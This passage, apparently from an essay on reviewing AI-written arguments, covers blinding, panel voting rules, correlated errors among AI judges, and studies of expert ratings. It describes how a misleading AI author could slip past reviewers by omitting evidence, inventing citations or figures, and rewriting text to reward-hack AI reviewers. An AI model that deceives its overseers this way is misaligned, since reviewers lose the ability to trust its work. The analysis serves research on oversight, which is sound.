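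Staying under such a limit would make an overseer much less capable. Saunders points out that if an overseer can see only a finite set of inputs, people could write down its response to each one and use the list instead. That list would leave out whatever people know only when they see a whole task. Christiano accepts, for example, that translation would get worse if no translator ever saw a complete sentence. Philosophical review would probably get worse too, since a reader who sees one premise at a time can't notice when a word changes meaning between premises. Saunders doubts that such an overseer would answer tricky philosophical questions well unless people had first worked out explicit rules for doing philosophy.

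Reviewers could still use part of this idea by asking experts narrow questions without showing them the larger argument. Christiano notes that "When did this happen?" might help decide whether an event contributed to the Great Depression or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. Someone who sees only the narrow question can't tell which, so the author of the larger argument has little chance to influence the answer. An organiser could similarly ask a zoologist how crabs in good and poor shells respond to shocks without mentioning animal protection law. The zoologist's answer would be hard to manipulate, but somebody would still have to read the whole argument to see what it left out.

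### What hiding the author costs

Without blinding, some readers dismiss AI-written work before they evaluate its content. The investor Paul Graham, quoted by Willison (2026), says he has never knowingly finished an AI-written email signed by a person. This policy protects him from bad AI-written arguments, but it also makes him miss good ones.

Blinding also hides whether an expert human wrote the text. Schwitzgebel, in Daily Nous in July 2026, counted expert human authorship as evidence of quality. Miller replied that authorship matters much less once a leading journal has published a paper. A commenter using the name Grumpy Logician disagreed, writing that papers vary dramatically in quality even at some top journals and that the author has usually thought about the topic far more than the referees have.

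Which of them is right depends on how good the reviewing is. To see this, take an informal figure from Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher and journal editor, in the comments on Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026). He had suspected a dozen or so submissions of being substantially AI-composed, and only one seemed promising enough to send to a referee. Suppose that one in three human submissions is as good, and that reviewers, as in the earlier example, pass 90 percent of good papers and 5 percent of bad ones.

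A human paper that passes this review has a 90 percent chance of being good, and an AI paper that passes has a 62 percent chance, so authorship is still strong evidence of quality. If both papers then pass a second, independent review of the same quality, their chances rise to 99 and 97 percent, and the author's identity hardly matters. Miller's reply therefore works when reviewing is strong. But if selection for approval has raised the pass rate for bad papers to 50 percent, a human paper that passes one review has only a 47 percent chance of being good, and an AI paper has a 14 percent chance. In that case, Schwitzgebel and Grumpy Logician have the stronger argument.

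The one-in-twelve figure is weak, however, because it covers only papers that Easwaran suspected, and better ones may not have made him suspicious. He recognised one other only after the referee sent comments. He also relayed a report from someone at OpenAI who had used AI to generate about 1,000 mathematics papers. Several dozen seemed to solve open problems that people cared about, but only about ten were worth reading.

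Those 1,000 papers apparently came more or less straight from the AI, whereas a human author usually drops many ideas before submitting a paper. The low rate may be due as much to this lack of selection as to the author being an AI. If a developer used a good test to discard the worst 99 percent of an AI's drafts, AI authorship would count much less against the rest.

Authorship is useful evidence only if readers can find out who the author was. Eli Alshanetsky argued that without a public way to verify authorship, a rule requiring human authors would depend on pledges and editors' hunches. Matthew Braham reported that his colleagues scored between 53 and 66 percent when tested on whether they could tell AI-written hotel reviews from human ones. If someone is right 60 percent of the time about both kinds of text, their guess should change the odds that a text is AI-written by a factor of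 only 1.5. Hotel reviews are short and formulaic, so philosophers may do better with a long paper in their own field.

Blinded reviewers don't know how much to trust a passage they can't follow, because they don't know whether a person or an AI wrote it. A commenter called Meme gave a half-finished paper to Claude, sometimes couldn't follow the reasoning in the text it generated, and had no confidence that those passages made sense. With human authors, Meme had nearly always assumed that a difficult passage would be worth the effort. The cautious policy is to count an unexplained step as a fault until someone can explain it, though this will also hold back some sound work that is badly written.

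An organiser can keep most of the evidence by finding out who wrote the text without telling the judges. The judges assess the content, and the organiser decides how strong their approval needs to be. With the base rates above, 90 percent confidence in a human paper requires a review that passes good papers at 18 times the rate of bad ones. The same confidence in an AI paper requires a ratio of 99, which two independent reviews of ordinary quality would easily provide.

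If all the submissions come from similar AIs, knowing which one wrote each submission doesn't help in choosing among them. Hiding the author's identity then loses very little information, and the organiser can use the low base rate of good work to set a stricter standard for the whole batch.

### How many objections should count

The organiser also has to decide how to combine several verdicts. Suppose each of five reviewers catches 40 percent of flawed works and wrongly flags 10 percent of sound ones, and that their mistakes are independent. If one objection is enough for rejection, a flawed work gets through only when all five reviewers miss the flaw, which happens about 8 percent of the time (0.6^5), so the panel catches 92 percent. If rejection needs a majority, the panel catches only 32 percent, fewer than a single reviewer would.

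The stricter rule flags more sound work by mistake. If five reviewers each wrongly object to 10 percent of sound works, and their errors are independent, at least one of them will object to 41 percent of sound works, while a majority will object to only 1 percent.

Now suppose that half of all flaws are invisible to everyone on the panel, and that each reviewer catches 80 percent of the rest. Each reviewer still catches 40 percent of flaws overall, so their individual records look the same as before. But the panel can't catch more than 50 percent, however many such reviewers join it.

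| Objections needed to reject | Catch rate if mistakes are independent | Catch rate if half of flaws are invisible to all | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 92% | 50% | 41% |
| 2 of 5 | 66% | 50% | 8% |
| 3 of 5 | 32% | 47% | 1% |

When reviewers share blind spots, rejecting a work over a single objection has little benefit. Compared with majority rule, it raises the catch rate from 47 to 50 percent and the false alarm rate from 1 to 41 percent, assuming false alarms are still independent. An organiser who assumed that the reviewers' mistakes were independent would expect a much larger gain in the catch rate.

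A different kind of reviewer would help more. Suppose a sixth reviewer catches 40 percent of the flaws that the other five can't see. If one objection is enough, the catch rate rises to about 70 percent. Under a majority rule it hardly changes, because the other five would outvote the sixth on those flaws.

### Condorcet's theorem and its conditions

The best-known argument for trusting a majority is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it applies when a group chooses between two options, such as guilty and innocent, by majority vote. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and their votes are independent, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

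If each reviewer has a 60 percent chance of being right, a majority of five is right 68 percent of the time and a majority of 25 is right 85 percent of the time. When each reviewer's chance is below one half, larger panels do worse. If each reviewer recognises a flawed argument 40 percent of the time, a majority of five recognises it 32 percent of the time and a majority of 25 recognises it 15 percent of the time. The same reviewers might pass sound arguments 90 percent of the time, so a good overall record doesn't show that a majority of them can be trusted with flawed ones.

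Independence is often the harder condition to meet. In their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that independence and competence are in fundamental tension. Philosophers of mind, for instance, become better judges of arguments about pain by learning the same literature and standard objections, which also gives them the same gaps. Dietrich and Spiekermann defend the modest conclusion that larger groups are more reliable, but reject the conclusion that huge groups are infallible, because it follows from premises that nobody has justified.

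Jury theorems also assume that one of the two options is objectively correct, as Dietrich and Spiekermann point out. If there is no objective answer to whether the law should protect crabs, the theorems give no reason to trust a majority vote on it. Narrower questions are more likely to have a correct answer, such as whether an argument uses "pain" in two senses or whether its author has left out three failed experiments. An organiser who wants to rely on the theorems should therefore ask the panel questions like these.

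### When reviewers miss the same things

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how far a panel of AI reviewers falls short of independence. Nine models from seven developers read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

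Kohli then used a formula from survey statistics to calculate how many independent judges the panel was equivalent to. If there are *k* judges and the average correlation between their errors is *r*, the effective number is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). The correlation is 0 if one judge's errors don't help predict another's, and 1 if the judges always err together. On the main set of 1,000 pairs the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. At that correlation, even an enormous panel would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

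The hypothetical panel with the shared blind spot does worse. The correlation between two of its reviewers' judgments of flawed works is about 0.67, so five of them are equivalent to about 1.4 independent reviewers.

Kohli's panel of nine was right on 72.0 percent of the pairs, and its best single member on 71.8 percent. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94 percent. All nine members agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1 percent of those, compared with about 0.02 percent expected from independent judges. Unanimity was still informative, since the panel was wrong much more often when its members disagreed.

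Choosing models from different companies helped very little, because pairs from the same company were only slightly more correlated than pairs from different ones. The three most correlated pairs were all made up of models from different companies. Asking the models to reason in writing before they answered raised the average correlation to 0.456. Giving more weight to the more accurate models also barely helped, even when Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights.

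Some of this correlation may come from the test. Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so even when all nine models reject the majority's label, their answer may be reasonable. But the panel was equivalent to only about 2.7 independent judges even on pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed, and to about 2.0 on a separate test with fixed answers. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and choosing a label is a much smaller task than reviewing an essay, so the exact figures may not apply to reviews of philosophy.

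Kohli roughly estimates that human panels are about twice as independent, with ten people equivalent to four to six independent judges. The estimate treats the people who labelled the sentences as interchangeable. It may also overstate the independence of a panel of specialists, who share more reading and training than people recruited to label sentences do.

Human reviewers can also lose their independence by consulting the same AI. In Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals*, an author describes two referee reports, the more positive of which now seemed clearly AI-written. AI detectors also flagged it, although the author knew that they are not very reliable. If three of five referees quietly base their reports on the same model's output, the organiser may have only two human judgements while believing there are five.

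Manipulation can make reviewers' errors more correlated than anything in their training does. Christiano imagines a person who has a destructive urge on one day in a million. A large group of such people could easily restrain one member who has the urge, but an argument that reliably convinces that person to do harm would also convince ten copies of them. A panel therefore protects well against its members' random lapses, but much less well against a text that exploits a weakness they share. The AI Security Institute worries about a milder case of the same problem, in which ten safety papers rest on one theory.

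### Judging alone or together

Reviewers' mistakes are more independent when they work alone, but then they can't learn from one another. *Supplement to Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) includes a hypothetical example in which discussion cuts the chance that each member is more likely to be wrong than right from 70 to 30 percent. Discussion could then turn a panel whose majority is usually wrong into one whose majority is usually right.

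Discussion might help the five independent reviewers catch more flaws. At least one of them notices the flaw in 92 percent of flawed works, but a majority vote overrules most of those objections. Suppose the reviewers instead discuss every objection, accept 80 percent of the correct ones and reject 80 percent of the mistaken ones. The panel would then catch about 74 percent of flawed works and wrongly reject about 8 percent of sound ones. Requiring two objections without discussion would wrongly reject the same share of sound works but catch only 66 percent of flawed ones.

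These gains depend on people recognising a good objection when someone else explains it, which is more likely for some objections than for others. Once a colleague points out that "interest" has changed meaning between two sentences, most philosophers can reread them and see it. They may find it much harder to tell whether a disputed intuition about crabs is a real problem for the argument.

Discussion can also make a panel worse. If four members of a five-person panel follow whoever speaks first, the panel has the catch rate and false alarm rate of a single reviewer. A flaw that nobody has noticed may never come up, though conversation sometimes leads people to a point that none of them had seen alone. If the members judge the work alone first, the organiser can show the group their written objections without names, so that the group considers an objection even if only one member raised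 it.

### One argument with three flaws

Suppose an AI submits this argument:

> Whatever has interests deserves moral consideration. It is in an oak's interest to get enough water, and Harlan and Voss (2014) found that oaks begin storing extra water weeks before a drought. Oaks therefore have interests and deserve moral consideration, so the law should forbid felling healthy ones.

The argument equivocates by using "interest" in two senses. The opening premise is most plausible if an interest is something a being cares about, while the claim about water is most plausible if it is only something that keeps a living thing healthy. Harlan and Voss don't exist. The AI also left out the objection that felling some healthy trees can leave more water for the others, so a law made for the sake of oaks might allow some felling.

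Rewriting could expose the equivocation. One rewriter might turn the premises into "whatever cares about what happens to it deserves moral consideration" and "oaks do better with enough water", making it obvious that they use "interest" in different senses. Another might replace "interest" with "stake" in both places and keep the equivocation. The organiser could reduce that risk by giving the two premises to different people and asking each for the most plausible reading. Neither would know which meaning the rest of the argument needed, so they couldn't choose a reading to make it work.

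Rewriting would not fix the citation. A faithful rewriter would copy it, and one who shortened it to "studies have found" would make it harder to check. Catching it requires the source check, which editors can partly automate. Schuklenk, an editor of *Bioethics* quoted by the Prindle Institute (2026), wrote that his publisher's automated reference check would have kept a flawed paper from reaching peer review there, though he was describing a tool his own journal uses. A check that only confirms that papers exist would also miss a real paper that the AI had misrepresented.

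Deleting the false citation hardly weakens the argument, because storing water doesn't show that a tree cares about anything. But the invented source is still important evidence about the author, so the organiser should tell the blinded reviewers about it. Otherwise they will trust the corrected text more than it deserves.

Blinding wouldn't directly catch any of the three flaws. It might help readers notice the equivocation, since a reader who believed an eminent environmental philosopher had written the argument might assume that "interests" had some subtle meaning covering both uses. But it could make the citation problem harder to notice, because a reader who knew an AI had written the argument would probably be quicker to suspect that Harlan and Voss were made up.

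A panel of five ethicists has a good chance of finding the equivocation, which is a familiar move in arguments about plants. All five may miss the omitted objection if none of them knows much about forests. Adding a forester would help more than adding a sixth ethicist, but the panel would have to give some weight to an objection that only the forester raises. An assigned critic could also find the objection by supposing that trees do matter morally and asking who might still oppose the ban. A fairly natural answer is people who manage forests for the benefit of the trees.

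The decision rule can treat the three flaws differently. If one person shows that a source doesn't exist, the text should go back without a vote. The panel should discuss the equivocation, since a defender might reply that "interests" has a single broad meaning and that the opening premise is true even in that sense. The panel also has to judge how much the omitted objection weakens the argument, because it defeats a complete ban on felling healthy oaks more clearly than it defeats the claim that oaks deserve moral consideration.

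Suppose the whole procedure has a 70 percent chance of catching the equivocation, a 95 percent chance of catching the false citation and a 40 percent chance of catching the omission, and that these chances are independent. Reviewers would find at least one flaw 99 percent of the time, but all three only 27 percent of the time. The most likely result, at 40 percent, is that they catch the equivocation and the citation but miss the omission. The AI could then fix those two flaws and submit an argument that still ignores what felling does for the remaining trees.

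## Experts rating arguments without knowing who wrote them

The catch rates in the oak example are made up, but several research groups have collected real verdicts by showing people a mix of human and AI-written texts without telling them which was which. None of these studies asked an AI to mislead its readers, so they are better evidence of how much experts agree, and how good AI-written work looks to them, than of how often experts would catch a dishonest argument.

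### Rating objections instead of conclusions

The study closest to philosophical review is LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, report that it contains 560 position texts, 1,461 objections to them and 2,140 expert ratings. The positions range from single sentences to long essays, on topics such as decision theory, ethics and the risks of AI. The argument about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is one of these positions. An earlier version, which the team described in 2025, had 951 objections, about half of them written by language models.

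The raters score objections because nobody can look up whether a philosophical position is true. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism and Bob has two objections. The first is that people's moral intuitions in cases like the trolley problem seem to depend on more than an act's consequences. The second is that utilitarianism runs into problems when amounts of welfare are infinite. Readers who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that the first objection is more central, that the second is harder to answer, and that the second hardly matters if Alice was only discussing finite cases. Cooper and colleagues infer from examples like this that an argument is easier to judge when readers can see what it is responding to.

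Raters give each objection seven scores between 0 and 1. Centrality is how much of the position depends on the claims under attack, and strength is how far the objection refutes those claims. Multiplying the two gives the share of the position that the objection refutes, so an objection that half refutes a claim on which half the position depends gets 0.25. The other scores cover correctness, clarity, irrelevant material ("dead weight"), whether the objection sticks to a single issue, and overall quality. Appeals to authority add nothing to strength, so "most philosophers think dualism is false" would get 0 for strength unless the critic also gave a reason.

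These rules suit a review based on content, but they would give limited protection against a misleading author. Raters have to verify an empirical claim only when that is easy. Otherwise they can score it by how likely they think it is to be true, so a plausible but invented experiment on crabs might lower an argument's score very little.

Arguments are also hard to rate when they omit known problems with the views they rely on. One position in the dataset holds that using IVF to select a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. A critic objects by appealing to person-affecting views, which say roughly that an act can be bad only if it is bad for someone. Many people find such views intuitive, but philosophers have raised serious problems for them. The raters had to decide whether to score the objection as it first appears or to take those problems into account. They tried to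 balance the two but did not always agree on how. A panel worried about selective reporting would need a firmer rule.

### How far the raters agreed

To measure agreement, four people each rated the same 52 objections, and two more rated 43 and 23 of them. They worked separately at first, then spent seven to eight hours discussing their differences. Cooper and colleagues compared ratings using a weighted average of the gaps between scores, with half the weight on the overall score. On the full set, each person's ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.081 to 0.127 before discussion and by 0.058 to 0.069 after it. GPT-5, the best AI they tested in 2025, differed from the final average by 0.169.

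The final figures probably overstate how much the raters agreed. Each rater was compared with an average that included their own ratings, and people who talk for eight hours may converge for social reasons, although the organisers told them not to change a score merely because others disagreed.

Emery Cooper's ratings suggest that rechecking helped, as well as discussion. She checked most of her scores a second time before seeing anyone else's, and her average distance from the group's final ratings fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could also consult ratings from AI judges, but felt that these helped much less than rechecking did. Giving reviewers time to reread a text before they meet may therefore achieve much of what a long meeting would.

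Most of the large disagreements came from different readings of the text or different views about how much detail an objection needs. In one case, raters largely agreed on an objection's strength even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was right. This single case gives limited support to the idea behind the dataset.

Three large disagreements remained after the discussion. One was about an objection to the claim that only interference by others can make people less free, so lack of money doesn't. The critic compared someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and found it odd to call only the second person unfree to walk, since both live under the same constraint. Cooper gave this objection 0.35 overall, while the other three raters gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. The raters couldn't agree on how compelling the comparison was.

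That disagreement matters because the dataset relies heavily on Cooper. She rated all but 16 of the 1,461 objections and is the only rater for more than half. If she alone had rated the objection about legs, its score would be 0.35, but the average of the four raters is 0.63. She isn't generally an outlier, though. On 209 objections that she and Caspar Oesterheld both rated, his scores differed from her first ratings by 0.139 on average, while GPT-5's differed by 0.208. But the raters are a small group who work together, so their agreement can't rule out shared blind spots.

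Except in some early ratings, the raters didn't see who had written each objection, but they could often tell when it was a language model. The model-written objections were disproportionately weak, while the long ones written by the researchers had a distinctive style and were almost always strong. A rater who recognised either style could have guessed the likely score before following the reasoning.

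Vague AI-written objections were also hard to rate. Some opened with a correct point, then continued in a way that suggested the AI hadn't understood it, and raters disagreed about how much credit the opening deserved. Cooper and colleagues note that it is easy to read a simple, obvious point into a vague text. Experts may do this more than other readers, because they already know the good objection that the text resembles. One safeguard is to ask reviewers to write out the argument they are giving credit for, so that others can check whether the text contains it.

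Nobody wrote the objections to deceive the raters, but the team deliberately included some AI-written objections on which its best AI judges disagreed, and some that those judges had mistakenly rated highly. These are a mild form of approval-selected error, since they passed a filter of AI approval. This selection makes LMCA a harder test for AI reviewers than randomly chosen objections would, but not necessarily for people, because the filter didn't use human approval.

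### The ceiling and the Conceptual Reasoning Index

LMCA's main use is to test whether AI reviewers judge arguments as experts do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. A score of 100 would mean the model's ratings rise and fall exactly in line with the experts'.

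The best achievable score is probably about 85, because the experts' ratings contain noise. A model with perfect judgement would still differ from the experts wherever they had misread a text or picked a slightly arbitrary number. A correlation of 0.85 means one set of ratings accounts for about 72 percent of the variation in the other (0.85²). A model that scored well above 85 would most likely have learned the raters' habits, mostly Cooper's. The same concern applies to a judge model that was trained on LMCA and that researchers have since used in an experiment on rewritten arguments.

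The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines LMCA, which has 60 percent of the weight, with two other tests that have 20 percent each. ACCoRD tests whether a model's opinions are consistent. For instance, a model shouldn't assign a higher probability to crabs feeling pain and remembering it than to crabs feeling pain at all. DTBench is a set of 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, many of them about an AI interacting with copies of itself.

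As of 10 August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. Cooper and colleagues put the ceiling at about 91, the score a model would get with 85 on LMCA and 100 on the other two. Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the team loosely estimates that models will start to approach the LMCA ceiling around August 2027. Models are already close to the ceiling on DTBench, where Claude Fable 5 answered 98 percent of the questions correctly. The team works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and built the test in collaboration with Anthropic, which also developed the leading model.

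An AI with a high score would be useful for screening large numbers of arguments, because it could apply roughly the experts' standards, and experts spend 5 to 15 minutes on even a short argument. But if the experts had overlooked the same flaw in many of the texts, a model that detected it would lose points.

### Law professors preferred AI answers

Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, asked 16 contracts professors from 14 US law schools to compare AI answers with answers by other professors in the group. The professors first wrote questions of the kind students ask in office hours, and the researchers selected 40. Each professor answered ten questions that someone else had written. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM answered all 40, and NotebookLM could consult the casebook that all the professors taught from.

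The professors then made 2,918 comparisons between pairs of anonymous answers, each time choosing the one they would rather give a student. They never judged their own answers. When comparing an AI answer with a professor's, they chose the AI answer about 75 percent of the time. All 16 judges preferred the AI answers overall, though one chose them only 56 percent of the time. Judges preferred the best professor's answers to the AIs' 51 percent of the time, and the weakest professor's 3 percent of the time. The AIs did about as well on policy questions, which have no single correct answer, as on questions about what a case or statute says.

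The researchers asked the professors to spend no more than about three minutes writing each answer and not to look anything up. The result therefore shows that AI answers compare well with what a professor might say to a student after class, but not necessarily with a professor's considered work. The answers were also usually only around 90 words long, which leaves little room for the kind of gap that can appear over several pages.

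Style doesn't seem to explain the whole preference. The researchers measured features such as length, structure, readability and confidence of tone, then calculated how often the AIs should have won on those features alone. The AIs won more often than that. Better content is a plausible explanation, but the difference could also come from a persuasive quality the researchers didn't measure.

Salinas and colleagues also checked whether the professors shared a standard. When at least two professors saw the same pair of answers, one from Gemini and one from a colleague, they agreed about 77 percent of the time on policy questions, 68 percent on cases and statutes, and 65 percent on doctrine and hypothetical cases. The researchers compared these figures with a minimum they calculated for each question and concluded that the professors did share a standard.

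As a rough baseline, two judges who each chose Gemini at random 76 percent of the time would agree about 63 percent of the time. The professors clearly agreed more often than that on policy questions, but on doctrine and hypotheticals, much of their agreement may just reflect that they all tended to prefer Gemini.

The professors had too little time to judge more models, so the researchers used an AI judge, Llama-4 Maverick, for further comparisons. Its judgments had matched those of the majority of professors about as well as the most typical professor's had. It ranked every AI above the professors on average and put Claude Opus 4.7 first.

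In another legal study, the German-law reasoning benchmark *BenGER* (2026), reviewers graded human and AI-written solutions without knowing the source. The AI judge, GPT-5.4-mini, passed a formal test of whether it could stand in for a human grader on human-written solutions, but failed it on AI-written ones. Its ratings of whether the result was correct correlated with human ratings at 0.76 for human-written solutions and 0.62 for AI-written ones. An AI reviewer that does well on human essays may therefore need a separate test before anyone relies on it for AI essays.

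The human reviewers in *BenGER* disagreed a lot. The highest and lowest scores for the same solution were 23.9 points apart on average, a gap comparable to several grade points. Their average score was much steadier, with a reliability of 0.84 on a scale where 1 would mean no noise. This supports using several reviewers when individual grades are noisy. It doesn't show that the average is correct, because an error shared by all the reviewers would make their scores look more reliable.

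### Philosophers gave AI answers higher marks over time

*Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which philosophy scholars and students rated anonymous answers to philosophical questions each year from 2023 to 2025. There were 16 raters in the first year, 14 in the second and 12 in the third. They proposed the questions they thought would best distinguish a human from an AI. Eleven philosophy professors each answered one question a year, and the latest model the researchers were using answered all of them. The raters scored every answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities.

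| Year | Model | Average AI score | Average human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025 the AI scored higher on all six qualities. Its lead was largest for coherence (4.7 against 4.0) and smallest for originality (3.8 against 3.6). Yet over the three years, the same raters expressed more doubt in interviews that an AI could really do philosophy.

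Meng and colleagues call this a paradox and suggest that the scoring criteria may miss things philosophers value, such as a willingness to question the premises of a problem. A simpler possibility is that the raters were right both that the answers read well and that the AI defended them badly. One rater described trying to reduce an AI's argument about free will to absurdity. The AI went back to its original points or brought in an irrelevant theory. The blind test couldn't reveal this weakness because each answer was a single text that nobody could reply to. If this explanation is right, an assigned critic who can question the author would find faults that a panel would miss by only reading the answers.

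But the study is weak evidence for the size of the AI's lead. It had only eleven human answers a year, and only four of the original 16 raters were professors. Meng and colleagues report no significance tests and describe their data analysis as ongoing. Their paper charts how long people took when working with an AI, although the methods section describes no such experiment. The rise in the AI's scores is large and fits the wider progress of these models, but the exact figures need replication.

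### Guessing the author

Hiding the author's name doesn't stop readers from guessing. In *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices, guessed whether a person or a language model had written each one, and indicated whether they agreed with it. Their guesses were consistently better than chance, but less than 75 percent were right.

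Participants had no overall preference for the human justifications, and in particularly difficult moral cases they favoured the AI ones. But they were less likely to agree with a justification if they believed, rightly or wrongly, that an AI had written it. The abstract doesn't describe the participants as experts, and philosophers might be better at guessing who wrote a text, or care less.

If expert reviewers have a similar bias, blinding would reduce it but not eliminate it. Suppose a reviewer takes ten points off any text she believes is AI-written, and her guesses are right 75 percent of the time for both kinds of text. AI-written texts would lose 7.5 points on average and human ones 2.5, a five-point disadvantage for the AI texts, compared with ten points if the names were showing. If her blinded guesses were right only 60 percent of the time, the disadvantage would fall to two points.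 A human author whose text she mistook for an AI's would still lose the full ten points.

A rewriter could easily remove some of the clues that people used by making length, typing errors and first-person pronouns similar across texts. These features affected both people's guesses and their agreement. Words associated with weighing costs and benefits, such as "lives" and "save", also had an effect. Garcia and colleagues suggest that people may have disagreed with such reasoning partly because they expected an AI to favour it. A rewriter can't remove that clue without changing the argument. For example, someone who defends the crab law because it would prevent a lot of pain at little cost might be rated lower for sounding like an AI, even after a careful paraphrase.

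This bias would make the AIs' success with the law professors and philosophers more impressive, because any rater who recognised the AIs' answers and marked them down would have reduced their lead. If some raters liked the style they associated with AI, they would have increased the lead instead. The law study hid names and tidied formatting but left in encouragement and praise, which are common in AI answers, though the professors often used them too. An organiser could check for either effect by asking reviewers, after they submit their scores, who they think wrote each text and how sure they are.

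People had trouble identifying AI-written philosophy even with much older models. In 2023, Eric Schwitzgebel and two colleagues tested a version of GPT-3 they had trained on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Experts on Dennett picked out his real answers more often than they would have by guessing, but less often than the researchers had expected. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-3 is far behind current models.

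### A test of original ideas

All these studies asked AIs to respond to someone else's question or position. Jacob Pfau designed a test of whether an AI could produce a good philosophical idea of its own. He described it in *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?*, a question on the forecast-betting site Manifold. Three judges, each with a philosophy degree or studying for one, would read summaries of four ideas, three from unfamiliar parts of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and one from an AI. Each judge would rank the ideas by how impressed they would be if a peer had thought of them. The AI would pass if at least two judges didn't rank its idea last.

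The plan combines rewriting with partial blinding. Pfau would summarize each idea for the judges and try to hide its source. Each summary would also cover earlier views on the topic so that judges could tell how original the idea was. A commenter pointed out that Pfau could favor the AI by choosing dull encyclopedia entries as its competition, so Pfau changed the rules to have each judge supply the next judge's summaries of encyclopedia ideas.

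The pass mark is low. If the AI's ideas were exactly as good as the encyclopedia's, each judge would pass them 75 percent of the time, and the AI would pass the whole test 84 percent of the time. In a comment, Pfau posted a rough formula that also covers weaker AIs and treats each comparison between two ideas as independent. By that formula, an AI whose idea beats any given encyclopedia idea only one time in four would still pass about 62 percent of the time, though Pfau thought the formula's estimates were too high.

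Pfau also planned to consult the previous judge and choose the AI ideas most likely to succeed. That is reasonable for testing whether an AI can ever produce an impressive idea, but a pass would be weak evidence of the quality of a typical AI idea. The selection would also favour ideas that impress judges on a short reading.

In mid-December 2025, while Pfau was preparing the judges' instructions, traders on Manifold gave the AI a 16 percent chance of passing. That is a forecast rather than the judges' verdict, so it isn't evidence of how good the AI's ideas were.

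### Good ratings and hidden faults

The law study comes closest to measuring how often experts notice bad answers. Professors flagged 12.06 percent of their colleagues' answers as harmful to a student's learning, compared with 3.53 percent of the AIs' answers. The simplest explanation is that the AIs gave fewer harmful answers, though the harm in their answers may also have been harder to see.

Suppose that 13.4 percent of both human and AI answers were harmful, and that the professors never flagged a harmless one. If they noticed 90 percent of the harmful human answers but only 26 percent of the harmful AI ones, their flag rates would almost exactly match the study's. Nothing in the study suggests that detection differed this much, and such a gap would be surprising in answers of about 90 words. But the flags alone can't rule it out, because nobody established beforehand which answers were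 harmful.

The same problem affects any attempt to use high ratings as evidence that an AI is trustworthy. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people accepted more wrong answers after the AI's training. Hiding the author wouldn't have helped, because people were responding to the answers themselves.

An author who wanted to mislead could exploit this. Suppose one version of the crab argument includes three later experiments that found no effect, and another omits them. A panel of philosophers who don't know about those experiments might rate the second version higher for clarity and strength, because it leaves fewer questions open. An organiser could measure this risk by randomly giving each version to half the panel and comparing the scores. If the misleading version did as well or better, the panel's approval would not be evidence that an argument included everything important.

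## Experiments that change the wording or the logic of a text

Giving reviewers two versions of a text can test the reviewers as well as the text. A good reviewer's score should hardly change when someone changes only the wording, but it should drop sharply when someone breaks the reasoning. Neither test requires knowing what score the original deserves, so both are useful in philosophy. Reviewers need to pass both, since a reviewer could pass the first perfectly by giving every text five out of ten.

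### Higher scores for the same study

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, randomly picked 60 papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference. A language model rewrote each paper to get a higher score, without running new experiments, at a cost of about 25 cents per paper. AI reviewers then scored the original and the rewrite from 1 to 10. The team tested all 24 combinations of four sets of instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. On average the rewrites scored 0.45 points higher, and the increase was statistically significant in nearly every combination.

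Both rewriting models were versions of OpenAI's GPT, and GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Anthropic's Claude did. This fits earlier evidence that language models favour text from their own family and is a reason to use different families for rewriting and reviewing.

The 0.45-point gain probably overstates the effect of wording, because some rewrites also changed the science. The team read five of the papers that had gained at least a point. Most of the changes were stylistic, but one rewrite included a new section of invented accuracy figures, and another included a new theorem that the original gave no proof for. A reviewer who believed the invented figures was responding to apparent evidence, so even a judge that ignored style completely could make the same mistake. That is also a serious failure, but the remedy is a source check.

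In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two language models rewrite 120 ICLR submissions, changing one aspect of the presentation at a time, once in each of two opposite directions. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. Five AI reviewers scored the rewrites. The team analyzed every rewrite, including those that scored lower than the original.

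| What the rewrite changed | Bolder or more elaborate version | More cautious or plainer version |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on the evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Technical formality | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Vocabulary and sentence structure | +0.02 | +0.01 |

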